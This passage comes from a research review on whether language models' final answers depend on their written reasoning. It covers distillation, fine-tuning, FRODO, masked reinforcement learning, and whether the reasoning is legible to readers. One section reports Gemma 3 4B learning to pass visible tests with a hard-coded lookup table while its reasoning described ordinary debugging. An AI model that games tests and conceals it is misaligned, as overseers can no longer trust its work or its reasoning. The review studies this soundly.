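The kinds of mismatch changed more. Li and colleagues call a step confabulated if its text disagrees with the model's internal estimate and the estimate hardly moves. At 32 billion parameters, confabulated steps fell from 57.6% of mismatches to 37.4%, while confident disagreements between the estimate and the text rose from 7.1% to 28.9%. They take confabulated steps to mean that the model has already chosen its answer and is writing for show. But a step would also fit the definition if the estimate stayed low after the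 text had stated the answer.

Two interventions give better evidence about these steps. Replacing their text lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, less than replacing neighbouring or random steps did. Cutting the reasoning off at one of these steps also left accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it off at a random step. This difference may partly reflect position, because a later cut leaves more of the reasoning in place. The answers therefore probably depended on some of the text but not all of it. Because these are overall figures, they do not show whether distillation made the answers depend more or less on the reasoning.

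### When the evidence changes

A distilled model can become more accurate while relying less on the text it is given. Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to answer questions about scientific papers, using a larger Qwen3 model as the teacher. For testing, they changed one fact in each paper so that the paper supported a different answer, and kept the question the same.

They compared three kinds of training. The first used only answers, and the second was ordinary imitation of the teacher's traces. The third was on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own response and training moves its probability for each next token towards the teacher's. The student is therefore trained on its own text, including its mistakes. The table also includes a fourth method, which the researchers designed to make the student follow the evidence.

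| Training | Right on the original paper | Right on the changed paper | Kept the old answer | Claims the paper supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.0% | 44.5% | 20.1% | 69.8% |
| Answers only | 50.2% | 43.8% | 23.7% | 67.5% |
| Imitation of traces | 51.4% | 42.3% | 29.6% | 64.2% |
| On-policy distillation | 52.4% | 39.2% | 35.8% | 57.0% |
| On-policy distillation with paired papers | 51.9% | 42.7% | 25.9% | 65.4% |

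The fourth column covers only questions that the model had answered correctly on the original paper. Imitating traces raised accuracy on the original papers by 2.4 points and lowered it on the changed ones by 2.2. On-policy distillation produced a larger gain on the original papers and a larger loss on the changed ones. It also raised the rate of keeping the original answer most on questions where the untrained student already favoured that answer without seeing the paper. The rate rose from 29% to 49% in the quarter of questions where this preference was strongest, and from 12% to 17% in the quarter where it was weakest.

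Xu and colleagues call this evidence bypass, but it differs from bypassing the written reasoning, because the paper is part of the prompt, P. A student might write the old fact in its reasoning and then take its answer from there. The answer would then depend on the reasoning, even though neither was based on the paper. The fall in supported claims suggests that the written reasoning did become less grounded in the papers. Nobody edited that reasoning to test whether the answers would change.

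The student's results depended heavily on what the teacher was shown. When the researchers showed the teacher, but not the student, the exact passage that settled each question, the student kept the old answer only 14.8% of the time, less often than before training. Its accuracy rose to 60.6% on the original papers and 52.6% on the changed ones. Distillation can strengthen or weaken a student's use of evidence, depending on how well the teacher's predictions reflect that evidence.

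### Fine-tuning that removes the trace

Developers often adapt a reasoning model to a new subject by fine-tuning it on questions and answers without reasoning traces. In *Reasoning-Trace Collapse*, Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions this way. They measured how often each model still wrote a complete, non-empty trace in the block its format reserves for reasoning.

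For Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, the rate on chemistry questions fell to zero, even as their accuracy rose to between 50% and 57%. For a Llama model distilled from R1, the rate fell to zero when the training examples left out the reasoning block, but was 71% when they included an empty one. For Qwen3-8B, leaving the block out was safer.

The damage spread to mathematics. With its default format, Qwen3-8B wrote a valid trace for only 60% of GSM8K problems. It got 98% of those right and 80% of all the problems right, which implies an accuracy of about 53% on the rest:

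(0.80 − 0.60 × 0.98) / 0.40 ≈ 0.53

The model may have skipped the trace more often on problems it would have got wrong anyway, so the missing traces may not have caused all of this difference.

In the loss, an empty block counts as a very short C, so the first term rewards the model for writing it. Leaving the block out of the loss removes that reward, and this preserved many more traces in most of the models. Training on traces from GPT-5-mini worked even better for the Llama model, which wrote valid traces in nearly every response, but it failed for Olmo-3-7B, whose rate on GSM8K fell to 22%.

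These rates measure whether a trace is present, not whether the model uses it. A model that produces no trace may also still reason. The chemistry answers in the training data began with an explanation, so the models may have learned to reason in the main response instead of in the reserved block. Twist and colleagues did not test whether the answers depended on those explanations.

### Training on reasoning that leads elsewhere

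Some researchers have changed the training so that a model does badly if it ignores its reasoning. *Making Reasoning Matter* introduced an early example in 2024, FRODO, which uses one small model to write the reasoning and another to answer from the question and that reasoning.

Its measure of dependence is an indirect effect like the one Zaman and Srivastava later used for hints, but calculated from accuracy on pairs of similar questions. In one pair, the first question asks whether Poseidon is similar to the god Vulcan, and the second replaces Vulcan with Neptune. The reasoning for the first ends in no, and the reasoning for the second ends in yes. The researchers keep the first question and swap in the second question's reasoning:

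indirect effect = accuracy(question 1, reasoning 1) − accuracy(question 1, reasoning 2)

The answer key is always the one for question 1. A large indirect effect means swapping the reasoning often turns a right answer into a wrong one.

FRODO trains the answering model with three losses. For the muffin problem, C is the written reasoning with 18 and C′ is the written reasoning with 20.

1. The ordinary loss, −log p(54 | P, C), rewards the right answer after the right reasoning.
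2. The counterfactual loss, −log p(56 | P, C′), rewards the answer that follows from the altered reasoning.
3. The ranking loss requires the model's score for 54 to be higher after C than after C′ by a set margin.

A model that gets 54 from the question can satisfy the first loss but not the others. The published formula for the ranking loss has the opposite sign from what this description implies, probably because of a misprint.

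The researchers compared FRODO with two simpler training methods on a 3-billion-parameter model. The table gives the indirect effect in percentage points on StrategyQA and on QuaRel, a set of questions about everyday physical relationships.

| Training | StrategyQA | QuaRel |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 19.4 | 19.4 |
| Ordinary training on traces | 32.2 | 29.2 |
| FRODO without the counterfactual loss | 34.6 | 28.7 |
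| FRODO without the ranking loss | 36.2 | 30.6 |
| FRODO | 39.9 | 31.2 |

Ordinary training on traces accounts for most of the increase, which is the most direct evidence in these studies that plain imitation can make answers depend on reasoning. However, the answering model received the reasoning as part of its input, so the experiment didn't test whether a model uses reasoning it wrote itself. The researchers also noticed that the reasoning for multiple-choice questions often contained the answer, and the ordinary model learned to copy it, so in those cases its answers depended only on the line that gave the answer.

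FRODO's further gain is harder to interpret because the indirect effect is a fall in accuracy, and a model that starts out more accurate can lose more. With reasoning from its own writing model, FRODO answered 82.1% of StrategyQA questions correctly, compared with 65.1% for a model trained on traces in the ordinary way.

Xu and colleagues used a similar idea for documents. They paired each training question with two versions of a paper that supported different answers, and added a loss that trained the model to favour, by a margin, the answer supported by the version it was given. A model that looks only at the question can do this for at most one of the two versions. The method recovered about two-thirds of the accuracy that on-policy distillation had lost on changed papers, though the student still did slightly worse on them than before training. Adding the changed papers without the margin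 made the student give the old answer less often but did not make it give the new answer more often, suggesting that avoiding the old answer is easier to learn than finding the new one.

### Changing how the model learns

Jia and colleagues used reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The model writes several responses to each prompt, a program scores the answers, and training makes the higher-scoring responses more likely. This has the same ambiguity as imitation, because the reward depends only on the answer. The researchers tried four changes to the step that updates the weights, leaving the responses and rewards unchanged.

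- *Attention masking* stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the training program computes the update. The model can still see the prompt when it writes its responses, so the two computations don't quite match.
- *Gradient masking* avoids that mismatch. The answer can attend to the prompt, but the update does not strengthen those connections.
- *Reasoning-only gradients* let only the positions in the reasoning contribute directly to the change in the weights.
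- *Adversarial prompt perturbation* shifts the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to disrupt the update, then trains the model on the disturbed version. This makes information taken straight from the prompt less dependable.

The first test was arithmetic with a hint from a Stanford professor, and the hint was right 75% of the time. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, Gemma 3 1B levelled off at about 75% accuracy and increasingly followed wrong hints, but its reasoning seldom contained the hinted number. All four changes made the number appear more often. This is weak evidence that the model was disclosing its use of the hint, because a model that works out the right answer itself will also write the hinted number whenever the hint is right.

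A second measurement bears on dependence. The researchers changed the hinted number either in the prompt or in the reasoning, and compared how far each change moved the probabilities of the answers:

(shift from reasoning − shift from prompt) / (shift from reasoning + shift from prompt)

The result is positive when the reasoning matters more. It grew more negative under ordinary training but stayed near or above zero with the two kinds of masking and with reasoning-only gradients. The adversarial method helped less consistently. With reasoning-only gradients, the model also wrote the hint down more often and relied on it less, since it was much more accurate when the hint was wrong.

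In the second test, Gemma 3 4B had to repair faulty programs and was rewarded for passing tests it could see. It learned to cheat by storing the expected outputs in a lookup table. With every method, nearly all the programs passed the visible tests, but only about 32% passed hidden ones. After ordinary training or gradient masking, the reasoning almost never contained the lookup table and described ordinary debugging instead. The other three methods made the table appear in the reasoning much more often, which did not stop the cheating but made it easier for an overseer to detect. The pattern was similar in a model with 12 billion parameters.

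The third test was whether the effect carried over to a situation the model had not trained on. Qwen2.5-7B trained on mathematics problems without hints and then received wrong hints in 1,000 new problems. Reasoning-only gradients did not change its accuracy without hints or how often it followed wrong hints. But when it followed one, its reasoning contained some sign of the hint about 90% of the time, whereas with ordinary training such signs became rarer. The two masking methods needed too much memory for a test of this size.

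The code and mathematics results mostly concern disclosure. Jia and colleagues' gradient-based scores also indicated greater dependence on the reasoning, but those scores estimate the effect of tiny changes, not of replacing a step. The changed-hint test in arithmetic is therefore their strongest evidence of dependence. Attention masking could in principle also work for imitation, by stopping the answer term from rewarding direct use of the prompt, but Jia and colleagues did not try this.

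Hase and Potts's counterfactual simulation training changes the reward instead. As Jia and colleagues describe it, the method rewards reasoning that helps a second model predict how the model being trained will respond to altered questions. Unlike the four changes to the update, it therefore needs another model during training.

### Copying and explaining

Plain imitation scores a model on how closely it reproduces written solutions, which does not test whether it has learned why each step follows. New questions make copying harder, and some of Pengmei and colleagues' models clearly learned more than the surface of the solutions, since they followed chains of relations between entities they had never combined before. Their failure to find the entity that appeared in both lists, however, suggests that they could reproduce the steps of an example without having learned the rule that connects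 them.

The targeted methods make the final answer depend on the written reasoning, but they don't teach the model why a step is valid. FRODO's counterfactual loss trains the model to give an answer that fits an altered version of the reasoning. Attention masking hides the question from the model when it writes the final answer. A model could satisfy both by using only the last step of the reasoning, without understanding the earlier ones.

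Training a model to explain each step may not make it use those steps. It could learn to give a good reason for halving 36 to get 18, yet still get the final answer, 54, directly from the question. A direct test would be to fine-tune one model on solutions that explain each step and another on the same solutions without the explanations. Changing the 18 to 20 in each model's own working and comparing their final answers would then show whether training on explanations makes answers depend on the steps.

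## Demonstrations and fine-tuning tested on the same material

Few studies have used the same solutions both as demonstrations and as training data. Ley, Tanneru and colleagues (2024), in *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models*, did so with GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, and tried only demonstrations with GPT-4. All three models are long outdated. The questions came from AQuA (algebra), LogiQA (logic) and TruthfulQA (817 questions about common misconceptions).

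Each model wrote reasoning traces for the training questions, and the researchers scored how much its answers seemed to depend on them. They put a few traces in the prompt as demonstrations, or fine-tuned the model on a larger number. They expected high-scoring traces to make a model rely more on the reasoning it wrote for new questions.

### The area-over-the-curve score

Ley and colleagues base their score on the test in which Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, but they score each trace separately instead of a whole set of questions together. After each cut, they record the probability the model gives to its final answer and plot it against the share of the reasoning shown. The score is the area above this curve.

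Suppose the muffin problem is multiple choice and the model writes three sentences. The first repeats the morning's sales, the second works out the 18, and the third adds it to 36. These probabilities are invented.

| Reasoning shown | Probability of 54 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 |
| One sentence | 0.2 |
| Two sentences | 0.6 |
| All three | 1.0 |

Joining the four points with straight lines gives three strips under the curve, each a third wide, with average heights of 0.15, 0.40 and 0.80.

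area under the curve = (0.15 + 0.40 + 0.80) / 3 = 0.45

score = 1 − 0.45 = 0.55

If the probabilities had been 0.9, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, the score would have been only 0.05.

### Results for the two routes

The researchers chose traces in several ways. In the simplest, the model wrote one trace per question, and the researchers picked from these at random or used all of them for fine-tuning. They also tested keeping only the highest-scoring traces, and having the model write ten traces per question and keeping the best of each ten. They repeated every method using only traces with correct answers.

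The table compares unselected single traces with the highest-scoring single traces. Each cell gives the average score on the test questions, with accuracy in brackets.

| Model and questions | Zero-shot | Demonstrations, unselected | Demonstrations, high-scoring | Fine-tuning, unselected | Fine-tuning, high-scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AQuA | 0.64 (60%) | 0.67 (55%) | 0.67 (57%) | 0.62 (57%) | 0.62 (58%) |
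| GPT-3.5, LogiQA | 0.40 (47%) | 0.40 (48%) | 0.47 (54%) | 0.49 (46%) | 0.51 (43%) |
| GPT-3.5, TruthfulQA | 0.30 (64%) | 0.32 (65%) | 0.30 (74%) | 0.29 (65%) | 0.32 (63%) |
| Llama 3 8B, AQuA | 0.61 (43%) | 0.65 (44%) | 0.63 (43%) | 0.62 (45%) | 0.63 (43%) |
| Llama 3 8B, LogiQA | 0.41 (38%) | 0.38 (43%) | 0.43 (35%) | 0.48 (42%) | 0.44 (45%) |
| Llama 3 8B, TruthfulQA | 0.23 (56%) | 0.24 (59%) | 0.24 (59%) | 0.27 (51%) | 0.31 (55%) |

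The largest gain came from fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on LogiQA traces. Its score rose from 0.40 to 0.49 with unselected traces and to 0.51 with high-scoring ones. That 0.02 difference is within the scores' margin of about 0.03, so selection added little. Across the six rows, selecting high-scoring traces raised the score by an average of only about 0.01 for both demonstrations and fine-tuning.

Ley and colleagues also tested whether each result differed significantly from the zero-shot score. For the two models tested with both methods, 5 of 48 results with demonstrations and 10 of 48 with fine-tuning were significant at the 5% level, and all of these were increases. Chance alone would produce two or three in each group. Fine-tuning did slightly better, but six of its ten significant results came from GPT-3.5 on LogiQA. The researchers call the gains from both methods marginal.

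Accuracy is harder to compare because its margin of error is about 5 points, which suggests that each test had only around 100 questions. Most of the accuracy differences in the table could therefore be noise. The clearest drop was for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, where high-scoring demonstrations lowered accuracy from 90% to 81% and raised the score from 0.04 to 0.09.

The researchers also report that fine-tuning for faithful reasoning on TruthfulQA cut accuracy by about 20%. Their figures show a drop that large only relative to models fine-tuned on questions and answers without reasoning. Llama scored 56% before fine-tuning, 75% after fine-tuning without reasoning, and 50–61% after fine-tuning on reasoning traces, so training on traces mostly failed to produce the gain that training without them did.

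Training on bare answers also gave Llama its highest scores for reliance on reasoning, 0.68 on AQuA and 0.65 on LogiQA, even though those examples contain no reasoning. This conflicts with the FRODO experiments, in which ordinary training on traces increased dependence more than training on answers did. Perhaps the training made Llama less confident before it had seen any reasoning. That would raise the score even if the model used its reasoning as before.

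### What the score can miss

A model that can answer without reasoning gets a low score by definition, as Ley and colleagues acknowledge. If it gives its final answer a probability of 0.9 at the start and the probability never falls below that, its score cannot exceed 0.1. GPT-4's score of 0.04 on TruthfulQA therefore shows that it rarely needed its reasoning there, but not that it ignored that reasoning.

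The score also depends on where the trace states the answer. Suppose a model gives the answer 54 a probability of 0.1 until it reads "the total is 54", and 1.0 from then on. If that sentence is the last of three, the score is 0.75. If it is the first, the score is 0.15, even though the model relies on the same sentence both times. Selecting high-scoring traces may therefore favour solutions that state the answer late, and a model trained on them could raise its score by learning to state the answer later.

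Question difficulty is a confound here too, because the highest-scoring traces in a training set probably belong to harder questions, which the model could not answer early. Generating ten traces per question and keeping the best one largely avoids this if the questions are chosen at random. Compared with unselected single traces, this method raised the average score by about 0.01 with demonstrations and 0.02 with fine-tuning. It also involved more random sampling, so the comparison is not exact.

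Another comparison suggests that question difficulty may matter. When GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on LogiQA, restricting the training data to right answers lowered the score under all four methods. With high-scoring single traces, the score fell from 0.51 to 0.44. The restriction probably removed many of the harder questions, but it also removed a large part of the training data, which alone could explain the fall.

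Inserting mistakes into the reasoning the models wrote after each treatment would help distinguish these explanations. Ley and colleagues used only early answering.

### Whether explanations cite what moved the answer

*Towards Transparent Reasoning* (McMillan, Dominici and colleagues, 2025) studied whether models' explanations disclose what influenced their answers. It used a measure from *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the measure with an example about hiring. GPT-3.5 compared a man and a woman applying for a nursing job and chose the woman 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' genders and changed nothing else, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and personal traits, but never gender.

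To calculate the measure, a second model lists the concepts in a question, such as gender and age, and rewrites the question with one concept changed or removed. The researchers estimate how much each change shifts the first model's answers and how often its explanations cite that concept as a reason. Then

faithfulness = correlation (effect on the answer, how often explanations cite it)

The correlation is calculated across the concepts in a question. It is 1 when explanations cite concepts in proportion to their effects and 0 when there is no relation. McMillan and colleagues point out that it can be high even when explanations cite many concepts and none of them has much effect.

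Three models each answered 20 questions about social stereotypes from the BBQ dataset and 20 medical exam questions from MedQA. Another ten questions from each set supplied the demonstrations. The table gives the correlation for zero, three and ten demonstrations, with 90% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Questions and model | None | Three | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| BBQ, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.91) | 0.51 (0.22 to 0.81) | 0.49 (0.19 to 0.79) |
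| BBQ, Llama 3 70B | 0.68 (0.37 to 0.96) | 0.69 (0.39 to 0.99) | 0.61 (0.32 to 0.91) |
| BBQ, Llama 3 8B | 0.66 (0.36 to 0.94) | 0.65 (0.35 to 0.94) | 0.68 (0.38 to 0.96) |
| MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini | 0.17 (−0.11 to 0.47) | 0.21 (−0.06 to 0.52) | 0.21 (−0.09 to 0.50) |
| MedQA, Llama 3 70B | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.51) | 0.15 (−0.14 to 0.44) | 0.15 (−0.12 to 0.46) |
| MedQA, Llama 3 8B | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.59) | 0.14 (−0.13 to 0.44) | 0.28 (0.01 to 0.58) |

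McMillan and colleagues conclude that the number and quality of demonstrations significantly affect faithfulness, but their intervals don't support this. The largest change from the zero-shot result is a fall of 0.14, for Llama 3 8B on MedQA. Each interval extends about 0.3 either side of the estimate, which implies a standard error of about 0.18. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of about 0.25 if they are independent, so the fall is little more than half a standard error.

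Overlapping intervals do not rule out an effect. Every condition used the same 20 questions, so a question-by-question comparison might be more precise, but the paper does not report one. On MedQA, eight of the nine intervals include zero, so it is unclear whether the explanations tracked what influenced the answers at all.

The evidence on the quality of demonstrations comes from an experiment that swapped GPT-4.1-mini's three demonstrations with Llama 3 70B's. On BBQ, the swap lowered GPT-4.1-mini's correlation from 0.51 to 0.49 and Llama's from 0.69 to 0.61. On MedQA, GPT-4.1-mini's fell from 0.21 to 0.16, but Llama's rose from 0.15 to 0.24. The intervals are as wide as before. These results do little to support the prediction that a model's own explanations help more than supplied ones.

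McMillan and colleagues also compared base models with versions trained to follow instructions, using only MedQA.

| Model | Base | Instruction-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.08 (−0.21 to 0.38) | 0.22 (−0.07 to 0.51) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.02 (−0.27 to 0.31) | 0.29 (−0.01 to 0.59) |

Even the gap of 0.27 for the smaller model is only about one standard error. The researchers add that the base models wrote longer and more confusing text, which may have misled the AI judge. Instruction training also differs from fine-tuning on reasoning traces, and in Xin's box-swap experiments it had little effect on whether larger models followed edited steps.

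*Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2025) tested disclosure in 75 models, 34 of them base models, by inserting a word into a question. In one case, describing a building as "greyish" changed Qwen2.5-72B's answer, but its explanation did not mention the word. Larger and more capable models did better on every measure. Lanham and colleagues had found that larger models depended less on their reasoning on most tasks, so greater size may increase disclosure while reducing dependence.

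### Training a model to explain itself

Fine-tuning has a clearer advantage over demonstrations when the training data describe what influenced the model. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) compared the two methods on three tasks: multiple-choice questions with hints, judgements about stories of personal conflict, and decisions to refuse a request. It reports that a base model given a few demonstrations scored only 14–18% on a measure of whether its explanations matched its behaviour. The same model did far better after it was trained to explain itself. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that training on specially constructed explanations generally improved disclosure.

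Ordinary reasoning traces don't show whether a hint in the prompt influenced the model that wrote them. A worked solution to the muffin problem, for example, shows only why the answer is 54. The advantage in these studies may therefore come from the training data as much as from fine-tuning itself.

### Persistence, cost and the direct path

Fine-tuning affects every later prompt, including those on other subjects. For example, training on chemistry answers made models skip their reasoning on mathematics. Demonstrations are easier to study and undo, because a researcher can remove one and rerun the same model on the same question. Removing a trace from the training data usually means training the model again.

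Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, analyse what both routes can contribute to a prediction. They measure the benefit in bits. If demonstrations raise the probability of the right answer from 1/8 to 1/2, they save two bits. On average, for context and weights alike,

bits saved = information stored about the new question + prior repair − decoding loss

Prior repair means correcting the model's general expectations about answers, such as their format. Decoding loss is how far the model's prediction falls short of the best one it could make from what it has stored. Demonstrations can repair the prior even when they contain no information about the new question. Chlon and Huang use this to explain why random labels still helped in the experiments by Min and colleagues. The formula covers only prediction accuracy, not whether the model used its written reasoning.

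The costs fall at different times. Fine-tuning is expensive at the start, while demonstrations add to the cost of every question. If F is the cost of fine-tuning, d the number of tokens in the demonstrations and c the cost of processing one of those tokens, fine-tuning becomes cheaper after

N = F / (c × d) questions

Suppose fine-tuning takes as much compute as processing 100 million prompt tokens. If it replaces 20,000 tokens of demonstrations per question, about the length of three DeepSeek-R1 traces, it saves compute overall after 5,000 questions. If it replaces only 800 tokens, that takes 125,000 questions. Reusing the model's stored internal states for the demonstrations reduces the compute they need per question, so fine-tuning takes more questions to become the more efficient option.

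Demonstrations can also influence the answer directly, without going through the written reasoning. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) measures reliance on demonstrations by comparing a model's performance when the demonstrations follow the correct rule with its performance when they consistently follow a wrong one. A large gap shows that the demonstrations affect performance, but not whether they do so directly or by changing what the model writes.

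Fine-tuning removes this path if the final prompt contains no demonstrations. But a model can also learn a shortcut in training and store it in its weights. If every right option in the training data has a black square beside it, the model may learn to pick the option with the square, and deleting demonstrations from the prompt will not change that.

### Generalising to new problems

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same facts either in its prompt or as training data. Some facts named a fictional person and then described her, and the model had to supply the name when given the description. It was almost always right with the facts in its prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning. The model was also better at combining statements such as "all glon are yomp" and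 "all troff are glon" when they were in its prompt.

The advantage of putting the facts in the prompt over fine-tuning was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger system of categories. On some tests, a smaller version of the model did worse with the facts in its prompt than after fine-tuning. The researchers also asked a model to draw inferences from the facts in its prompt, then added those inferences to the training data. This improved fine-tuning considerably and often made it work better than putting the facts in the prompt.

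Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) reached a different result with artificial languages in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*. They showed 18 open models strings of symbols that followed a grammar, then tested whether the models gave new grammatical strings a higher probability than slightly altered ones. On the grammar the models had learned, fine-tuning usually worked better than learning from the prompt, and it made every model nearly perfect with enough examples. Learning from the prompt varied widely between models and was worst with rare symbols. On altered grammars, the two methods did about equally well, and both succeeded only on the closest variant.

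These results may be compatible, since combining facts is easier when all of them are in the prompt, while learning a statistical pattern benefits from many passes over many examples. Worked solutions may require both combining facts and learning patterns. Neither the experiment on facts nor the one on grammars tested written reasoning, but Lampinen and colleagues also ran a small experiment on learning a procedure, which comes closer to testing it.

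The task used invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, somewhat like differentiation. For example, 35ˣ × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 35ˣ + x³⁵ × meep(x). The test expressions combined familiar kinds of function in new ways. When there were few examples, putting them in the prompt generally worked better than fine-tuning on them. As the number of examples grew, fine-tuning improved, while performance with the prompt hardly changed.

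The researchers then added a short reflection to each training answer, such as a remark that the expression multiplies an exponential function by a trigonometric one. With eight training examples, reflections helped when placed before the answer but not after it. Random statements about mathematics did not help either. The benefit may therefore have come from what the model wrote before answering a new question, rather than from extra information in the training examples. But reflections placed after the answer also made less sense in context, and reflections written by a language model did not help even when placed before it. Changing the model's own reflection, such as by calling the exponential function a logarithm, would test whether its answer depended on that text.

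## Studies of whether the reasoning can be read and checked

An experimenter can change the 18 to 20 in the muffin problem and record the new answer without checking whether anyone can follow the reasoning. Legibility depends on a reader, and studies of it differ in who reads the reasoning and what the reader has to do.

Some studies show people the reasoning and ask how easily they followed it. These ratings are direct, but a reader can feel that she understands a solution without noticing a mistake in it. Other studies give part of the reasoning to a weaker model and test whether it can finish the problem. For example, a small model might see only "half of 36 is 18" and have to reach the answer, 54. This measures performance instead of opinion, but it can reward reasoning that gives the answer away. A third approach is to check whether each step is true. This measures how far a reader can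 rely on the text, not how easily she can follow it, since "half of 36 is 20" reads as easily as "half of 36 is 18".

### Human ratings of training traces

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) tested whether the traces that work best for training are also the easiest to read. The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen3 models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on questions about which facts in a passage were true at the same time. They used four kinds of trace: DeepSeek-R1's own reasoning, summaries of it in under 100 words, explanations of it written afterwards, and short traces that a program assembled from the relevant facts. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, wrote the summaries and explanations.

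Separate groups of 25 people then rated five examples of one kind of trace on a scale from 1 to 5. The paper reports the ratings as medians, though values such as 4.84 look like averages.

| Rating | R1 traces | Summaries | Explanations | Program's traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I could follow each step without confusion | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| The reasoning fits the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
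| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

R1 traces produced the highest accuracy in every model except Qwen3-8B, but people rated them lowest. The program's traces got the best ratings for clarity but produced the lowest accuracy of the four kinds. Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should use traces only to improve performance, and should write separate explanations for people.

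The difference in ratings is large, but it does not show that hard-to-read text trains models better, because the four kinds of trace also differ in length and content. A short summary, for example, may leave out steps a student model needs. The participants seem to have rated the training traces rather than the reasoning the fine-tuned models later wrote. Nobody asked them to find a mistake, so the study measures how readable the traces seemed, not how well people could check them.

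### Whether a weaker model can finish the problem

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected about 84,000 reasoning traces from 12 open reasoning models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic questions. They gave two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama 3.2 1B, progressively longer parts of correct traces and had them finish the problems. A trace's *transfer utility* is the small models' average accuracy across all the points where the trace was cut off.

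Transfer utility is high when another model succeeds early. This is nearly the opposite of Ley and colleagues' score for dependence, which is high when the original model becomes confident late. A trace that states its answer in the first line would therefore tend to look both legible and unused. To check for this, Roytburg and colleagues excluded every partial trace that already contained the answer. The models' ranking stayed similar, with an average correlation of 0.84.

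The paper reports that the most accurate models have the lowest transfer utility. GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, ranked first in accuracy and eleventh in transfer utility, but Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, third and fourth in accuracy, ranked first and third in transfer utility. The paper gives a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, apparently counting each model's result on each set of questions separately. The correlation between the 12 models' published overall ranks is only about −0.17, which could easily be chance.

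R1 ranked high, but people rated its traces poorly. These results do not contradict each other, because the two studies compared R1's traces with different alternatives, but the studies may also have measured different qualities. Longer traces had higher transfer utility (a correlation of 0.68), and repetition that tires a person may give a small model more chances to pick up the method. The version of Qwen that DeepSeek distilled from R1 ranked only tenth, so in this one pair, at least, imitating R1's traces did not teach a model to write traces as useful to weaker models as R1's.

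The researchers also asked small models to judge whether complete traces were right or wrong. In mathematics, the traces that a small model flagged as wrong were more often actually wrong if they came from a model with high transfer utility. The correlation was 0.90 for mistakes the researchers inserted and 0.87 for the models' own mistakes, though the second figure fell to 0.48 after an adjustment for length. In graduate-level science, no positive relationship remained after that adjustment. A small model can redo a sum, but it can check a claim about chemistry only if it has the relevant knowledge, so legibility depends on the reader as well as the text.

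### Imitation compared with reinforcement learning

Fine-tuning on written solutions rewards a model for the wording of its reasoning, because the loss includes −log p(C | P). Reinforcement learning that scores only the final answer puts no such pressure on C. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study what follows from this difference. RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, such as a point for each correct answer, and language drift is movement away from the way people write. They define drift as

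drift = average over prompts of KL(human text ‖ model's text)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is large when the model gives a low probability to text that people would write. Fine-tuning on solutions provably keeps drift below a fixed limit, whereas reinforcement learning can improve the reward while drift grows without limit. The limit for fine-tuning depends on the training solutions, so imitating R1's traces keeps a model close to R1's style, which may not be easy to read.

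Sullivan and Koller also prove that any cap on drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and suggest that overseers may have to accept less readable reasoning from stronger models. The proof does not establish this, because its definition of drift includes the answer as well as the reasoning. If people sometimes get the muffin problem wrong, a model that always writes perfectly clear working and answers 54 has infinite drift, because it gives their wrong answers a probability of zero. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this theorem can come entirely from the answers. They reply that if a model wrote human-like but wrong reasoning on problems too hard for people and still answered correctly, its words would have changed their meaning. But a model could instead write correct reasoning that people could follow, even if they would rarely have produced it themselves.

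They trained three small base models on GSM8K, five times with each method. Three other models then read between 0% and 90% of each trace, without the question, and guessed the trained model's answer. In the table, a negative difference means the readers did worse with traces from reinforcement learning. The last column compares versions of the models with similar accuracy.

| Base model | Accuracy, fine-tuning | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Difference in legibility | Difference at similar accuracy |
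|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 32% | 23% | −0.24 | −0.28 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 24% | 12% | −0.17 | −0.18 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 63% | 79% | +0.02 | +0.01 |

Qwen could already solve many of the problems and gained most of its accuracy by learning to stop after its answer, while Llama and Gemma had to learn more. Sullivan and Koller infer that drift occurs when a task requires new behaviour. This is plausible, but it rests on three models and one set of problems. In one drifted trace, Llama confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

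The measure may favour fine-tuning for other reasons. A trace that contains "18 in the afternoon" and uses the 36 from the question would look illegible to the readers, because they never saw the question. The readers have probably also seen many solutions written in GSM8K's style, which fine-tuning teaches directly.

### Better answers and more false steps

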